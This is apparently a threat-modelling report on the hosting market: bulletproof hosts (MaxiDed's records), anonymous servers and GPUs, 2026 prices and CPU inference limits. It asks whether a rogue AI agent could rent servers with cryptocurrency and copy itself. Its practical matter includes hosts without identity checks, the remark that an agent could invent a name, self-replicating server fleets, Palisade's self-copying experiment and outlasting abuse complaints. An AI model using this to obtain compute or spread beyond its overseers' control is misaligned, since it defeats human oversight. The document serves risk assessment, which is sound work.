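MaxiDed accepted 23 payment methods over the years, three of which no customer ever used. WebMoney, an online payment service, brought in $1.49 million and Bitcoin $1.32 million. The other methods together brought in about $577,000. PayPal became difficult to use in 2015, and MaxiDed gave it up in early 2018. In late 2017 it had added eight more cryptocurrencies, apparently to guard against losing another payment service.

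MaxiDed paid its merchants only through the payment services WebMoney and Epayments, and paid its upstream providers through WebMoney and PayPal. A host can therefore take Bitcoin from its customers and still depend on ordinary payment companies to pay for its machines. A government that wanted to disrupt such a host might find the supplier side of the business easier to reach.

MaxiDed customers paid invoices from a prepaid account. If an upstream provider switched off a server partway through the lease, the customer got no refund for the remaining days. MaxiDed also charged for reinstalling a server after a takedown, and in one conversation it demanded a $300 "abuse fee" to turn a suspended server back on. The customer protested that the company had known what the server was for. In another case, a blocked customer admitted running botnet software on a server, and an administrator then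 gave the customer a new address and reinstalled the machine.

The servers were less protected from shutdown than the term "bulletproof" implies. Upstream providers ended the leases of 2,656 servers early, a little under one in five of the total. Another 6,483 ran until their leases expired, and 5,117 continued past the first lease. Customers mostly provided their own resilience by treating servers as disposable, and Noroozian and colleagues suggest "agile abuse enabler" as a better name for such a host.

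The share differs surprisingly little between risky and harmless uses, because customers with risky uses chose shorter leases. A rough correction is possible. If upstream providers remove servers at a constant daily rate *r*, a share *s* of servers will end early during a lease of *L* days, where

*s* = 1 − e^(−*rL*), so *r* = −ln(1 − *s*) / *L*

The last column of the table applies this to a 30-day month, with the median lease as *L*.

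| What the offer permitted | Median lease, days | Ended early | Median days lost | Rough loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abuse | 91 | 15.7% | 10 | 5% |
| File sharing, streaming, adult content | 92 | 18.2% | 23 | 6% |
| Chained VPNs, servers for sharing files by torrent | 90 | 23.0% | 28 | 8% |
| Gambling, link spam, pharmacies, ignored copyright notices | 61 | 19.6% | 13 | 10% |
| Internet scanning | 46 | 15.4% | 3 | 10% |
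| Spoofing | 31 | 19.2% | 6 | 19% |

On this estimate, a server in the riskiest group was more than three times as likely to disappear in a given month as one in the safest. The true monthly rates were probably lower in every group, because many servers ran for longer than one lease. Customers also abused servers in the "no abuse" group, so the first row includes a fair number of spammers. An agent that attracted no complaints should do better. One that scanned other people's computers for weaknesses could expect to lose servers regularly, even at a host that had explicitly agreed to the scanning.

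### Whether demand or supply limited the market

MaxiDed took in $3.4 million over seven years. After it paid its merchants and upstream providers, about $280,000 remained. It still had to pay for staff, an office and equipment, so its profit was well under that amount. On the same accounting, it lost money in 2017 and in the first months of 2018.

Much of the poor result came from one customer, DepFile, a file-sharing service that MaxiDed's owners also ran and hosted on servers from their own marketplace. DepFile was a major distributor of child sexual abuse material. It earned about $4.4 million from 2013 onward but never paid its bills, leaving a debt of about $399,000. Noroozian and colleagues speculate that the owners valued MaxiDed mainly as a cheap and safe source of servers for DepFile.

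The researchers conclude that demand, rather than supply, limited the market. Customers bought only 3,066 of the 14,931 abuse-permitting offers, about 20 percent, in 9,439 orders. The small markups support this conclusion, because scarce servers should have cost more. The database lists over 308,000 registered users, but most came from three bursts of apparently artificial sign-ups. Only 6,782 users bought a server, and a third of them never bought one that permitted abuse.

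The number of unsold offers may overstate how many servers were available. A merchant could list a server by copying a web page and did not have to buy it until a customer paid, and thousands of listings might have drawn on the same limited stock at one upstream provider. The low prices are better evidence that servers were plentiful, as is the continuous supply of servers for scanning and spoofing, the uses most likely to anger a provider.

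These findings come from a small business: MaxiDed managed at most 1,620 servers at once, including those that didn't allow abuse. The records show that merchants could meet that demand cheaply, but not what would have happened if agents had tried to rent 100,000 servers. Merchants would have needed far more accounts at the upstream providers, and fraud screening that misses a few orders a day might well detect thousands.

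The MaxiDed record ends in 2018 and covers one unusually large company. At the time of the seizure, MaxiDed had 2,921 abuse-permitting offers, while five comparable hosts had between 3 and 55. The record's prices are out of date, and MaxiDed's connection with DepFile makes its profit a poor guide to the profits of other hosts. But no later study seems to have had comparable access to a host's accounts. MaxiDed's way of obtaining machines was not specific to those years, and newer research suggests that the practice has continued.

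### Reselling since 2018

*Hiding in Plain Sight*, a study by the internet-scanning company Censys, describes the same movement away from hosts with their own networks. Large internet and VPS providers lease machines or addresses to intermediaries, who rent them out with fewer restrictions. Because the abuse then mixes with ordinary traffic, other networks cannot simply block the host's whole address range.

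Censys tracks such operations through the names of Windows machines. Windows gives each new installation a random name, but a host that copies one prepared installation onto many machines also copies its name. One such name appeared on 2,531 machines, and 2,162 of them also had identical network settings. The largest cluster was at a host with links to cybercrime, and the rest were spread over many medium-sized European providers. The method can locate copies of an installation but cannot identify who rented the machines, since unrelated customers may use the same copy.

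A host that owns its machines and addresses can ignore complaints for longer than a reseller can. Censys used decoy computers run by the security company GreyNoise to measure how long attacking machines stayed active. At ordinary cloud providers, half of the activity had stopped after 10 days. On networks known for bulletproof hosting, this took 43 days. Customers' habits may explain part of the difference, since some attackers abandon cheap servers quickly. But the difference also fits the MaxiDed records, in which a reseller's customers lost servers because an upstream provider objected. The drawback of ownership is that the host has a recognisable network that others can block.

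Much of the retail trade now advertises on Telegram, a messaging service with large public groups. In *A Bulletproof Business?* (2026), Ricaldi, Kyurkchiev and Pekaric examined 1,116,071 messages that 167 cybercriminal communities posted between January 2023 and March 2025. They labelled 261 messages by hand, trained a simple text classifier on them and applied it to the rest. It classified 207,244 messages, or 18.6 percent, as advertising some kind of infrastructure.

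Each message could fall into several categories. Of the infrastructure messages, 81 percent offered systems for sending bulk email, 60 percent general hosting, 38 percent ready-made logins to remote Windows machines, and 11 percent virtual private servers. About 38 percent of the messages advertised bulletproof services, as did 62 percent of those offering hosting. This category is loose. The researchers define it as a claim to survive complaints or police action, but their typical keywords also include "offshore" and "no logs", which a privacy host might use too.

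The number of sellers is more informative than the number of messages. Ricaldi and colleagues count 2,010 advertising accounts. The busiest account posted 3.4 percent of the infrastructure messages, and the top 50 posted 48 percent. One community carried half of the messages. Closing it would disrupt much of the advertising, but its 562 sellers could advertise the same machines elsewhere the next day.

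These figures have wide margins of error. A person checked samples of the messages the classifier had marked as infrastructure and found that 78 to 84 percent were labelled correctly. In communities unlike those it had learned from, only 41 percent of its hosting labels were correct. Sellers also repeat their adverts, and one person can use several accounts. The study measures advertising, so it doesn't estimate how many servers these people control or whether the servers survive complaints.

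One of its sample adverts offers a server with two virtual processors and 4 GB of memory for $4 a month, close to the retail price of a similar machine at a cheap mainstream host in early 2026. A reseller could charge this little by accepting a tiny margin. So could someone selling access to a server without its owner's knowledge, or to one paid for with a stolen card.

### What an ordinary server costs in 2026

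Upstream prices rose sharply in 2026. Hetzner, a large German host, charged €2.99 a month for its smallest current cloud server until April, when the price rose to €3.99, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hetzner to raise prices by up to 37 percent from April 1*. It rose again on 15 June, to €5.49, according to Hetzner's *Price adjustment*, bringing the total increase to 84 percent in under three months. A server with the same number of processors and the same memory, but different processors and twice the storage, rose more steeply, from €7.99 to €19.49. heise online's *Up to 200 percent* gives an average June increase of 99 percent for cloud servers in Germany and 158 percent for those in the United States.

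Resellers pass such increases on. Elestio, which sells servers on Hetzner's machines, applied the April rise to both existing and new customers. In June, Hetzner kept the old terms for existing contracts and charged the new prices only for new orders and changes of size. An agent that copies itself or has to replace a suspended server would therefore pay the new price each time.

The table compares servers of the same size to estimate what customers pay for anonymity. *Cloud Pricing Comparison (2026-08)* (Suominen, 2026) gives early August prices and specifications for eight mainstream providers. Five smaller hosts published comparable lists between April and September 2026: 1vps.nl, Fornex (*VPS plans & pricing*), Serverspace (*vStack cloud*), Alwyzon (*Virtual Servers (VPS)*) and yourserver.se (*Linux VPS*). These five are grouped by company size, regardless of their identity checks. Hosts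 that sell privacy publish fewer comparable prices, so the table uses Cloudzy for the two smaller server sizes and Njalla, a privacy host, for the largest. The Njalla price comes from *Njalla Pricing Plans & Top Alternatives in 2026*, published by the software directory Spotsaas.

| Memory | Mainstream hosts | Smaller hosts | Hosts that sell privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | €1.55 to €11.95 | €1.59 to €7.00 | €3.03 to €6.05 |
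| 2 GB | €2.59 to €26.29 | €2.99 to €9.00 | €6.50 to €13.01 |
| 4 to 4.5 GB | €4.97 to €24.92 | €4.99 to €36.93 | €45.00 |

Prices are per month, with dollars converted to euros at Suominen's rate of €0.87 per dollar. The servers have one to four processor cores and between 10 and 128 GB of storage. Some price lists exclude sales tax, and others do not mention it. The lowest mainstream prices require a contract of 6 or 12 months, and Suominen's figures for Amazon and Google are based on a three-year commitment. An agent that might lose its server next week would get little value from those discounts.

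The price ranges are so wide that the type of host explains little of what a small server costs. The closest match is at 1 GB of memory, where Cloudzy, DigitalOcean and Linode each offer one virtual processor, 25 GB of storage and a terabyte of traffic. Suominen lists the two mainstream clouds, DigitalOcean and Linode, at $6 and $5. Cloudzy's list price of $6.95 is 16 percent above DigitalOcean's and 39 percent above Linode's, but its "limited time" offer of $3.48 is 42 and 30 percent below them. So the premium for skipping the identity check is modest if the discount is really temporary and negative if it is not. Cloudzy's own customers pay nothing extra for anonymity, because they all choose from the same plans.

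Njalla's server with three cores, 4.5 GB of memory and 45 GB of storage costs €45. That is about 2.25 times the median price of €19.99 for nine mainstream plans with two virtual processors and 4 GB of memory, and nine times the price of the cheapest mainstream plan. Customers may be paying for Njalla's legal stance or reputation, and a small company also has fewer customers to spread its costs across. One price from one directory is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

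The prices of two other privacy hosts fall somewhere in between. BitLaunch's own servers start at $10 a month, roughly twice the entry price of the clouds it resells. BitLaunch described its own machines as more competitively priced than the resold ones, which implies that customers pay it a markup for access to a mainstream cloud without the paperwork. FlokiNET, which caters to activists and journalists, charged €25.99 in July 2021 for a Romanian server with 2 GB of memory and 50 GB of storage. WHTop's *Floki NET Romania VPS II, € 14.99/mo. on Linux VPS* now lists a plan of the same name at €14.99. If its specifications are unchanged, the price has fallen by 42 percent and is well within the mainstream range.

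Censys includes FlokiNET's network among 39 that security researchers associate with bulletproof hosting, but such groupings are uncertain. From outside, a host that refuses to remove controversial material may look much like one that shelters criminals, and prices are not enough to distinguish them.

Taken together, the evidence points to three rough levels of premium:

- A host that merely skips the identity check may charge about the same as a mainstream cloud.
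- Permission for abuse added 40 to 54 percent at MaxiDed, and far more for the riskiest uses.
- A specialist privacy host can cost more than twice the mainstream median.

The figure for the first level comes mainly from one company and the figure for the last from a single price, so neither is a market average. For an agent that needs only a small server, the difference between these levels is a few euros or tens of euros a month, and the cost of the model would usually matter more.

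Bigger machines cost more everywhere, again with no clear extra charge for anonymity. Cloudzy charges about $110 a month for 32 GB of memory and 12 virtual processors, and about $200 for 64 GB and 16, though these appear to be discounted prices. Among the smaller hosts, yourserver.se charges €160 for 32 GB and €320 for 64 GB, with fewer cores than Cloudzy, and Serverspace charges €205 for 32 GB.

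Tenants who move often pay more for dedicated servers, because each new server usually carries a setup fee. Hetzner charges €97.30 a month for one of its ordinary models plus a €49 setup fee, and the fee on most of its other standard models is also about half a month's rent. If upstream providers shut down one server a month, a tenant would pay about 50% more than the advertised rent, plus the value of any prepaid days lost. Hetzner's virtual servers have no setup fee and are billed by the hour, so they are cheaper for a tenant who expects to lose them.

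## GPUs, and what an AI agent can run without them

Ordinary servers are easy to rent with cryptocurrency, but few of these hosts also rent GPUs, the chips that large AI models normally run on. The July 2026 version of BitLaunch's comparison of 13 hosts that call themselves private or anonymous mentions GPUs at only one, Cloudzy. Two others have advertised GPUs elsewhere, bringing the total to three.

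### The GPUs on offer

Cloudzy's *GPU VPS Hosting*, a sales page from May 2026, lists four cards: the RTX 4090 (24 GB of memory), the RTX 5090 (32 GB), the "RTX 6000 Pro" (48 GB) and the A100 (80 GB). Cloudzy may have mislabelled the RTX 6000 Pro, since Nvidia's current card of nearly that name has 96 GB and an older one has 48 GB. Customers get the whole card and can rent up to four 4090s or A100s in one server. Prices start at $506.35 a month, which probably includes Cloudzy's 35 percent discount for paying for a year. Without the discount, the price would be exactly $779 a month.

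BitLaunch also rents GPUs, although its comparison leaves them out. It resells slices of the A40, a 48 GB Nvidia card, from the mainstream cloud Vultr, according to a separate announcement. The slices have 1 to 16 GB of memory, so the largest has a third of the card's memory.

VSYS, a host founded in Ukraine, offered a "Pro GPU" dedicated server for $299 a month in May 2024, according to WHTop's *vsys.host Pro GPU, $ 299.00/mo. on Linux/Windows Dedicated*. A year later, its entry in cPanel's partner directory still advertised machines for GPU computation and cryptocurrency mining (cPanel makes server-management software). VSYS may have changed its range since then.

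None of these hosts appears to add an identity check for GPU orders. BitLaunch requires only its usual email address and password, and VSYS advertises all its services as anonymous. Cloudzy advertises sign-up by email, though BitLaunch reports that Cloudzy also asks for a full name and blocks temporary email addresses. An agent could invent a name, so the name requirement would hardly slow it down. Neither Cloudzy nor BitLaunch publishes its stock, so it is harder to tell whether an agent could get a GPU on a given day.

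Three of 13 is a minimum, because BitLaunch's reviewers were comparing privacy, networks and support and had little reason to note GPUs. They did not mention BitLaunch's own GPUs. The share is higher, at three of seven, among the hosts in Cherry Servers' guide to paying with cryptocurrency. The guide lists GPU servers at Cherry Servers and Vultr, and Cloudzy also offers them. The share is probably higher because the guide includes large general-purpose clouds.

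Some of the GPUs in this part of the market are useless for AI. ishosting's *Rent GPU Dedicated Server* offers a machine from $101.67 a month with an Nvidia NVS 310, a card made to run office monitors. WHTop's *PrivateAlps GPU Server V2, € 1,049.00/mo. on Linux Dedicated* (2025) describes a Swiss server that requires no identity check and has old Intel processors and 64 GB of RAM, but it does not name the GPU. SurferCloud, which advertises servers without identity checks, promotes recent RTX 40-series cards alongside P40s, which date from 2016.

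### GPU prices

The closest mainstream prices date from February and March 2026, and they may have risen since, as ordinary server prices did. DigitalOcean charged $3.44 an hour for an Nvidia H200, according to WHTop's *Digital Ocean GPU Droplet*, and $1.99 an hour for AMD's MI300X, according to WHTop's *GPU Droplet*. MassiveGRID's *No.1 Powerful GPU Servers* lists a monthly price for a much smaller card, the RTX 4000 Ada. The table compares these with prices from Cloudzy and from *GPU Dedicated Server* by OperaVPS, a host that accepts cryptocurrency. The table lists an RTX 4090 for Cloudzy's cheapest plan, but that is an assumption.

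| Seller and card | GPU memory | Price per month | Per GB of GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| OperaVPS, GTX 1030 | 2 GB | $214 | $107 |
| OperaVPS, RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | $434 | $27 |
| Cloudzy, cheapest plan, paid yearly | 24 GB | $506 | $21 |
| Cloudzy, same plan, probable monthly price | 24 GB | $779 | $32 |
| MassiveGRID, RTX 4000 Ada | 20 GB | $450 | $22 |
| DigitalOcean, H200 | 141 GB | $2,477 | $18 |
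| DigitalOcean, MI300X | 192 GB | $1,433 | $7 |

These prices include the rest of the server, and those other components vary a good deal. Even so, customers who pay in cryptocurrency seem to pay roughly the mainstream price for a small card, or up to 50% more. They are at a greater disadvantage with large models. Cloudzy's biggest configuration, four A100s, has 320 GB of GPU memory, while two MI300Xs have 384 GB and would cost about $2,900 a month at DigitalOcean.

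### Why so few hosts rent them

GPUs are expensive to buy, and Cloudzy says this is why its annual discount is 35 percent on GPU plans and 50 percent on ordinary ones. But many hosts in this market are resellers, which buy no hardware. BitLaunch, for example, resells DigitalOcean's ordinary servers. DigitalOcean also rents out six GPU models, but BitLaunch's announcement lists only the A40 from Vultr, and purchase cost can't explain that choice because BitLaunch wouldn't be buying the GPUs.

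The risk of idle time affects more hosts. A host can divide an ordinary machine among dozens of small customers and lose little when one leaves, but a GPU rented whole has only one customer. Suppose a host pays $6,000 for a GPU server and rents it out for $500 a month. It recovers the money in a year if the server is always rented, and in two years if the server is idle half the time. Large sellers have idle GPUs too. DigitalOcean rents out spare ones on the condition that it can take them back, and its *Spot GPU Droplets vs On-Demand GPU Droplets* warns that prices may change daily with the amount of idle capacity.

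Those idle GPUs also suggest that hosts can get GPUs, though supply is limited in other ways, such as location. DigitalOcean's *GPU Droplet Availability by Region* listed on-demand GPUs in only four data centres in August 2026. A reseller that depended on DigitalOcean could therefore offer GPUs, but with little choice of country.

Fraud explains identity checks at mainstream sellers better than it explains the shortage of GPUs at anonymous hosts. An old forum thread, *Vast.ai*, describes the problem at a marketplace where people rent out their own GPUs. The marketplace had cut its credit for new users from $20 to $2, and said any increase would depend on the balance between legitimate users and people who only wanted to use the credit to mine cryptocurrency. Mining on free credit or a stolen card costs the miner nothing. A miner who pays rent in advance has to earn more than the rent, and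 if that were easy, the host would mine for itself. Hosts that take prepayment therefore have little to fear from miners, and VSYS even advertises to them.

Upstream providers don't seem to forbid the trade outright either, since Vultr supplies BitLaunch with GPUs, though its acceptable-use rules cover GPUs as well as ordinary servers.

GPUs are most likely scarce at these hosts because demand is weak and the hardware could sit idle. The uses that BitLaunch describes as typical, such as websites, email and game servers, don't need a GPU. If this is right, the shortage would give little lasting protection against AI agents. An agent that ran its model day and night and paid in advance would be an excellent customer for a GPU host, and enough such agents would give more hosts a reason to offer GPUs.

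### Agents that copy only their program

An API-dependent agent doesn't need to rent a GPU, because the AI company runs the model. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, considers how such an agent could spread, using OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for running agents, as its example. A handful of text files, about 50 KB in total, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. The framework is free to download, so the agent only has to send those files to a new server. In the essay's example, a woman tells her agent to make a copy on DigitalOcean, and it does so with her login while she sleeps.

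The essay allows 1 MB for an agent's files, including some history, and 1 TB for the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, so an agent that hosts its own model is about a million times larger. At 10 megabits a second, the files take about a second to upload and the weights take more than nine days.

Such an agent needs so little from its server that the free plans of some mainstream clouds might be enough, as the essay points out. An anonymous host is useful when a mainstream cloud has closed the agent's account, or when the agent has cryptocurrency but can't use anyone's payment card or login.

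The AI company can stop all the copies at once by refusing their requests, and it is also better placed than the host to notice them. It can read every request, while the host sees only encrypted traffic to an AI company, which looks much like the traffic from any website with a chatbot. The essay still recommends that hosts look for servers that call AI companies frequently. A privacy host would have to monitor its customers more closely to follow this advice, and most of the servers it found would belong to ordinary businesses.

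A banned agent may be able to switch to another supplier, such as OpenRouter or AI/ML API, both of which Qu and colleagues list as taking cryptocurrency. Its new model may be weaker, though. The essay argues that in early 2026 only the most advanced models could work as long-running agents. That gave a few companies a strong veto, which will weaken as more models, including open-weight ones, become good enough.

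The renting and copying don't require an AI model at all. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, describe EternalSeedBox, a conventional program that shares freely licensed videos and rents its own servers with Bitcoin through a marketplace called SporeStack. Every 12 hours, each server checks its money and acts according to fixed rules:

- If it has less than two days of paid time left, it sends its Bitcoin to the richest server it knows of in the fleet.
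- If it has less than 30 days left, it buys more time.
- If it is rich enough, it rents a new server, installs the program there and passes on 40 percent of its remaining Bitcoin.

"Rich enough" means the parent could still afford 60 × (1 + *c*) days of rent after paying for the child. *c* measures caution and lies between 0.35 and 0.9, so a parent must keep 81 to 114 days of rent in reserve. Each child inherits its parent's *c* with a small random change.

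Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the real program against replicas of the Bitcoin network and of SporeStack. With €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. With simulated income, the fleet kept 40 to 80 servers running over 510 days, during which 268 started and 190 died. Less cautious lineages spread faster when income was high. Cautious lineages did not survive better when income stopped, although the researchers had expected them to.

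This is good evidence that a simple program can manage the rent and the copying, but the income was artificial, and few people have reason to complain about free videos. Every server also checked a public code repository once a minute and installed any update, so whoever controlled the repository could have stopped the whole fleet with one change.

### The speed limit on a server without a GPU

A self-hosting agent on an ordinary server has to run its model on the main processor, or CPU. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each token, the CPU must read every parameter the model uses, and it has to fetch them from the server's main memory because the fast memory on the chip is far too small. That sets a ceiling:

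tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of parameters read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read from memory each second. Developers can make a model run faster within this limit by storing its parameters less precisely. A parameter normally takes 16 bits, or two bytes. At 4 bits it takes half a byte, so the CPU can read four times as many parameters in the same time, but the model loses some accuracy.

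*Pipeline-Native Transformers* (Poperszky, 2026) explains why the limit is memory and not arithmetic. A typical modern CPU can perform about a trillion operations a second but read only about 50 GB from memory, or 20 operations per byte. A model stored at 4 bits needs one multiplication and one addition for each half-byte parameter, or four operations per byte. The CPU therefore spends most of its time waiting for data.

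A server reads fewer parameters per token when it runs a sparse model. Most of such a model is divided into parts called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, one of Poperszky's examples, uses 8 of its 128 experts at a time. As its name indicates, it has 26 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion for each token. The server still needs enough memory for all 26 billion, because the next token may need different experts.

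The same arithmetic shows that some of Cloudzy's GPU advertising is wrong. Cloudzy claims that a 24 GB RTX 4090 can run a model with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits, but the parameters alone take 35 GB. It also recommends the 32 GB RTX 5090 for the same model at 8 bits, where the parameters take 70 GB. Either card could run the model only if part of it, or most of it for the RTX 5090, stayed in the server's much slower main memory.

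### Three servers and their ceilings

The smallest useful case is a virtual server with 8 GB of memory running a model with 8 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, the parameters take 4 GB, which leaves some room for the operating system and the text. If the server had all of Poperszky's 50 GB a second of memory bandwidth to itself, it could generate at most 50 ÷ 4, or 12.5, tokens a second.

It would usually have less, because customers share the physical machine's bandwidth. At Regxa, one of the hosts in BitLaunch's sample, users report that their servers spend 50 to 80 percent of the time waiting while other customers use the processor. A host may also object to a model that runs constantly. Customers of another host in the sample say that it shuts down cheap servers for heavy processor use.

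Servers.guru's *Anonymous VPS* listed an 8 GB server with four processor cores for €19.99 in October 2024, about $23 at the exchange rate used above. BitLaunch believes Servers.guru mainly resells Hetzner's machines, and Hetzner has raised its prices steeply since then, so the current price is probably higher. A version of the server with cores reserved for one customer cost €21.99 in November 2024, according to Servers.guru's *Cloud Servers*.

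OperaVPS offers a mid-sized dedicated server with a 24-core AMD EPYC 7402P processor and 64 GB of memory for $194 a month. The processor has eight memory channels, each of which can deliver 8 bytes 3.2 billion times a second, or about 205 GB a second in total. Gemma 4 26B-A4B would take up 13 GB at 4 bits per weight and read about 2 GB per token, so it could generate at most about 102 tokens a second. That maximum would fall to about 26 if the host had filled only two of the eight channels, a detail that price lists rarely include.

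The largest open-weight models need a different class of machine. A sparse model with 1.05 trillion parameters that uses 49 billion of them per token takes about 525 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, and reads 24.5 GB per token. A recent server processor with 12 memory channels can reach about 460 GB a second, close to the 500 GB a second that *Striking the Right Balance between Compute and Copy* (2025) gives for current server CPUs. This limits the model to about 19 tokens a second (460 ÷ 24.5).

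Some well-known models of this class are a little lighter. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes Kimi K2 as having a trillion parameters and using about 32 billion, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion and uses about 37 billion. On the same server, they could generate at most about 29 and 25 tokens a second, respectively. The true limits are lower because the 4-bit version of Kimi K2 described in the paper keeps several parts of the model at 16 bits.

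At OperaVPS's price per gigabyte of memory, such a server, with 768 GB, would rent for an estimated $2,300 or so a month. It could cost half that, since the number of processors doesn't need to rise in proportion to memory, or more than $2,300 if few hosts stock one.

The table assumes the agent writes constantly for 30 days. The last column shows half the ceiling, which is closer to the speeds researchers have measured.

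| Server and model | Ceiling, tokens per second | Rent per month | Tokens per dollar at the ceiling | Tokens per dollar at half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB virtual server, 8 billion parameters | 12.5 | $23 | 1.4 million | 700,000 |
| 64 GB dedicated server, sparse, 26 billion | 102 | $194 | 1.4 million | 700,000 |
| 768 GB dedicated server, sparse, 1.05 trillion | 19 | about $2,300 | 21,000 | 11,000 |

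The two smaller servers cost about the same per token, so an agent that could afford the dedicated server would get a larger model and much higher speed for a similar price per token. Each token from the trillion-parameter model costs about 65 times as much, because its server has to read 12 times as many bytes per token as Gemma requires, and most of the server's expensive memory holds experts that are idle at any given moment.

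### What researchers have measured

Real servers run below these ceilings, often by half. *Llama-Mobile* (2026) reports tests of an 11-billion-parameter model on Graviton4, a server processor designed by Amazon. At 8 bits per parameter, the model generated 26.4 tokens a second and the processor read 258 GB a second, around half of what current server CPUs can offer. At about 2.7 bits, the processor read only a third as much data per token. Speed would have tripled if bandwidth were the only limit, but it rose just 39 percent, to 36.8 tokens a second. The processor probably spent much of its time unpacking the compressed parameters.

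On a Pixel 8a phone, the compressed model took up 3.73 GB and generated 3.8 tokens a second, using half of the roughly 25 GB a second that the phone's memory could deliver. A cheap virtual server on a busy shared machine might run it about as fast.

Poperszky's measurements are relevant to the mid-sized server. On a rented Amazon machine with 32 virtual processors, llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on CPUs, generated 4.75 tokens a second with a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. The model was dense, meaning it used all its parameters for every token, so the machine was reading about 76 GB a second. vLLM, another widely used program, generated only 1.65 tokens a second with a similar model, so the choice of software can matter as much as the server.

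Poperszky's own program ran a sparse model of 30.9 billion parameters at 5.94 tokens a second. That was only 25 percent faster than llama.cpp with the dense model, even though his program read only the experts it needed. His model has an unusual design, so it is a poor guide to Gemma's exact speed, but the result is still a reason to doubt that an ordinary server would come close to 102 tokens a second.

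For the largest models, the nearest published results come from machines that combine CPUs with a GPU. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 with its 671 billion parameters stored at roughly 4 bits each. Three programs generated 14, 22 and 28 tokens a second on short inputs. These speeds are close to the ceiling calculated for DeepSeek-V3, but the programs also used a GPU, and a CPU alone would probably be slower.

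In the same tests, DeepSeek-R1 took up 404 GB, or 4.8 bits per parameter rather than 4, because 4-bit formats store extra numbers for decoding the compressed values and keep some parts of the model at higher precision. At that rate, the trillion-parameter model would need about 630 GB, and its maximum speed would drop to about 16 tokens a second. Cloudzy's four A100s have 320 GB of memory in total, which is too little for either model.

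GPUs can also fall well short of their ceilings when they serve a single user. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that Nvidia's small L4 reached 81 percent of its peak bandwidth, while the far more powerful H100 reached only 27 percent. It attributes the gap to the time the CPU takes to launch each step of work. A lone agent would therefore leave much of an expensive card's bandwidth unused.

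### Long inputs and parallel work

As a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for every token in what engineers call the KV cache. It has to read this cache again for each new token. Both *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* and *RooflineBench* (2026) therefore add it to the data that the processor must move:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (bytes of parameters + bytes of cache)

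Agents accumulate a lot of text, such as web pages, error messages and records of their own earlier steps. In an 8-billion-parameter model with the design of Llama 3, the cache grows by about 131 KB per token at 16 bits, so after roughly 30,000 tokens it is as large as the 4 GB of parameters. By then, the small server's maximum speed has halved to about 6 tokens a second, and the parameters and cache together fill all 8 GB of its memory. The agent would have to drop some of its history, compress the cache or rent a bigger server.

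Larger systems also slow down on longer inputs. In the DeepSeek-R1 tests, the fastest program dropped from 28 tokens a second on short inputs to 19 at 128,000 tokens. KTransformers, a competitor, dropped from 22 to about 15. Both lost about a third of their speed, although the paper calls the fastest program's decline graceful and its competitors' decline sharp.

The model must also read its input before it can write anything, and computing power limits how fast it can do this. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a processor handles many input tokens together and reuses each parameter after loading it, so it can come close to its full computing power. CPUs have much less computing power than GPUs. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion operations per input token. At Poperszky's trillion operations a second, 30,000 tokens would take eight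 minutes, and a virtual server with a few cores would need longer. For the trillion-parameter model, a server five times as powerful would take almost ten minutes. The agent can save the cache to avoid rereading the same text, but each new document or web page adds to the wait.

A GPU has its greatest advantage in parallel work. When it generates replies for many users at once, it loads each parameter once and uses it for all of them. A CPU can do this too, but it soon runs out of computing power. By Poperszky's figures, a CPU has 20 operations available per byte and needs four for each stream of text, so about five streams would use it fully. Each stream also needs its own cache. Sparse models gain less from sharing loaded parameters, because different streams often use different experts.

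Database Mart's *NVIDIA GPU Server Hosting* lists the RTX 5090's memory bandwidth as 1.79 TB a second, almost nine times that of the mid-sized server. The card can do about 59 ordinary arithmetic operations for each byte it reads from memory, and many more with its special circuits for AI. A company that sells access to an open-weight model can therefore spread the cost of a GPU over many customers. An agent with its own server pays for the whole machine, so it would probably get cheaper tokens from such a company if one accepted its cryptocurrency, though it would then depend on that company.

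### What the models could do at these speeds

Nobody appears to have published agent benchmark scores for any of these three combinations of server and model. Standard scores are at best an upper limit, because testers usually run models on fast GPUs and often at higher precision. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs* acknowledges that the 4-bit version of DeepSeek-R1 loses some fidelity. A slow model can also run out of time on a task it would otherwise complete.

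An 8-billion-parameter model is far smaller than the models that the essay on OpenClaw considered capable of long-running work. It could write short texts, sort messages, and perhaps follow a fixed routine for renting servers. But EternalSeedBox follows such a routine without any model, so the small model would add little to an agent's chances of survival.

The evidence is better for the mid-sized server, because Palisade Research's experiment with break-ins and self-copying worked with a version of Qwen that has only 27 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up about 13.5 GB, which fits easily in OperaVPS's 64 GB machine. That machine could generate at most about 15 tokens a second, and Poperszky's result with a dense model of similar size suggests that 5 is more realistic. If a break-in took 100,000 tokens of output, generating them at 5 tokens a second would take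 more than five hours. That is slow, but a $194-a-month server could do it without a GPU. BitLaunch's largest GPU slice could hold the same model, but with hardly any of its 16 GB left for the cache. The sparse Gemma model is about as large as Qwen and much faster, but Palisade's result doesn't show whether it could do the same work.

Models with around a trillion parameters are the most likely of the three to manage long tasks without help. On the large server, such a model might write about 800,000 tokens a day at half its maximum speed, enough for substantial work that doesn't need quick responses. Renting that server would cost about $540 a week. The blog-writing agent that Qu and colleagues describe earned about $200 a week, which would pay the mid-sized server's rent four times over but cover less than half the large server's.

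## How the hosts deal with abuse complaints

Hosts rarely shut down a paying agent's server unprompted. They typically learn of abuse only when someone notifies them, according to *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (Noroozian, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016). How long the agent keeps its server therefore depends largely on whether anyone complains and whether the host acts on the complaint.

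### The route of a complaint

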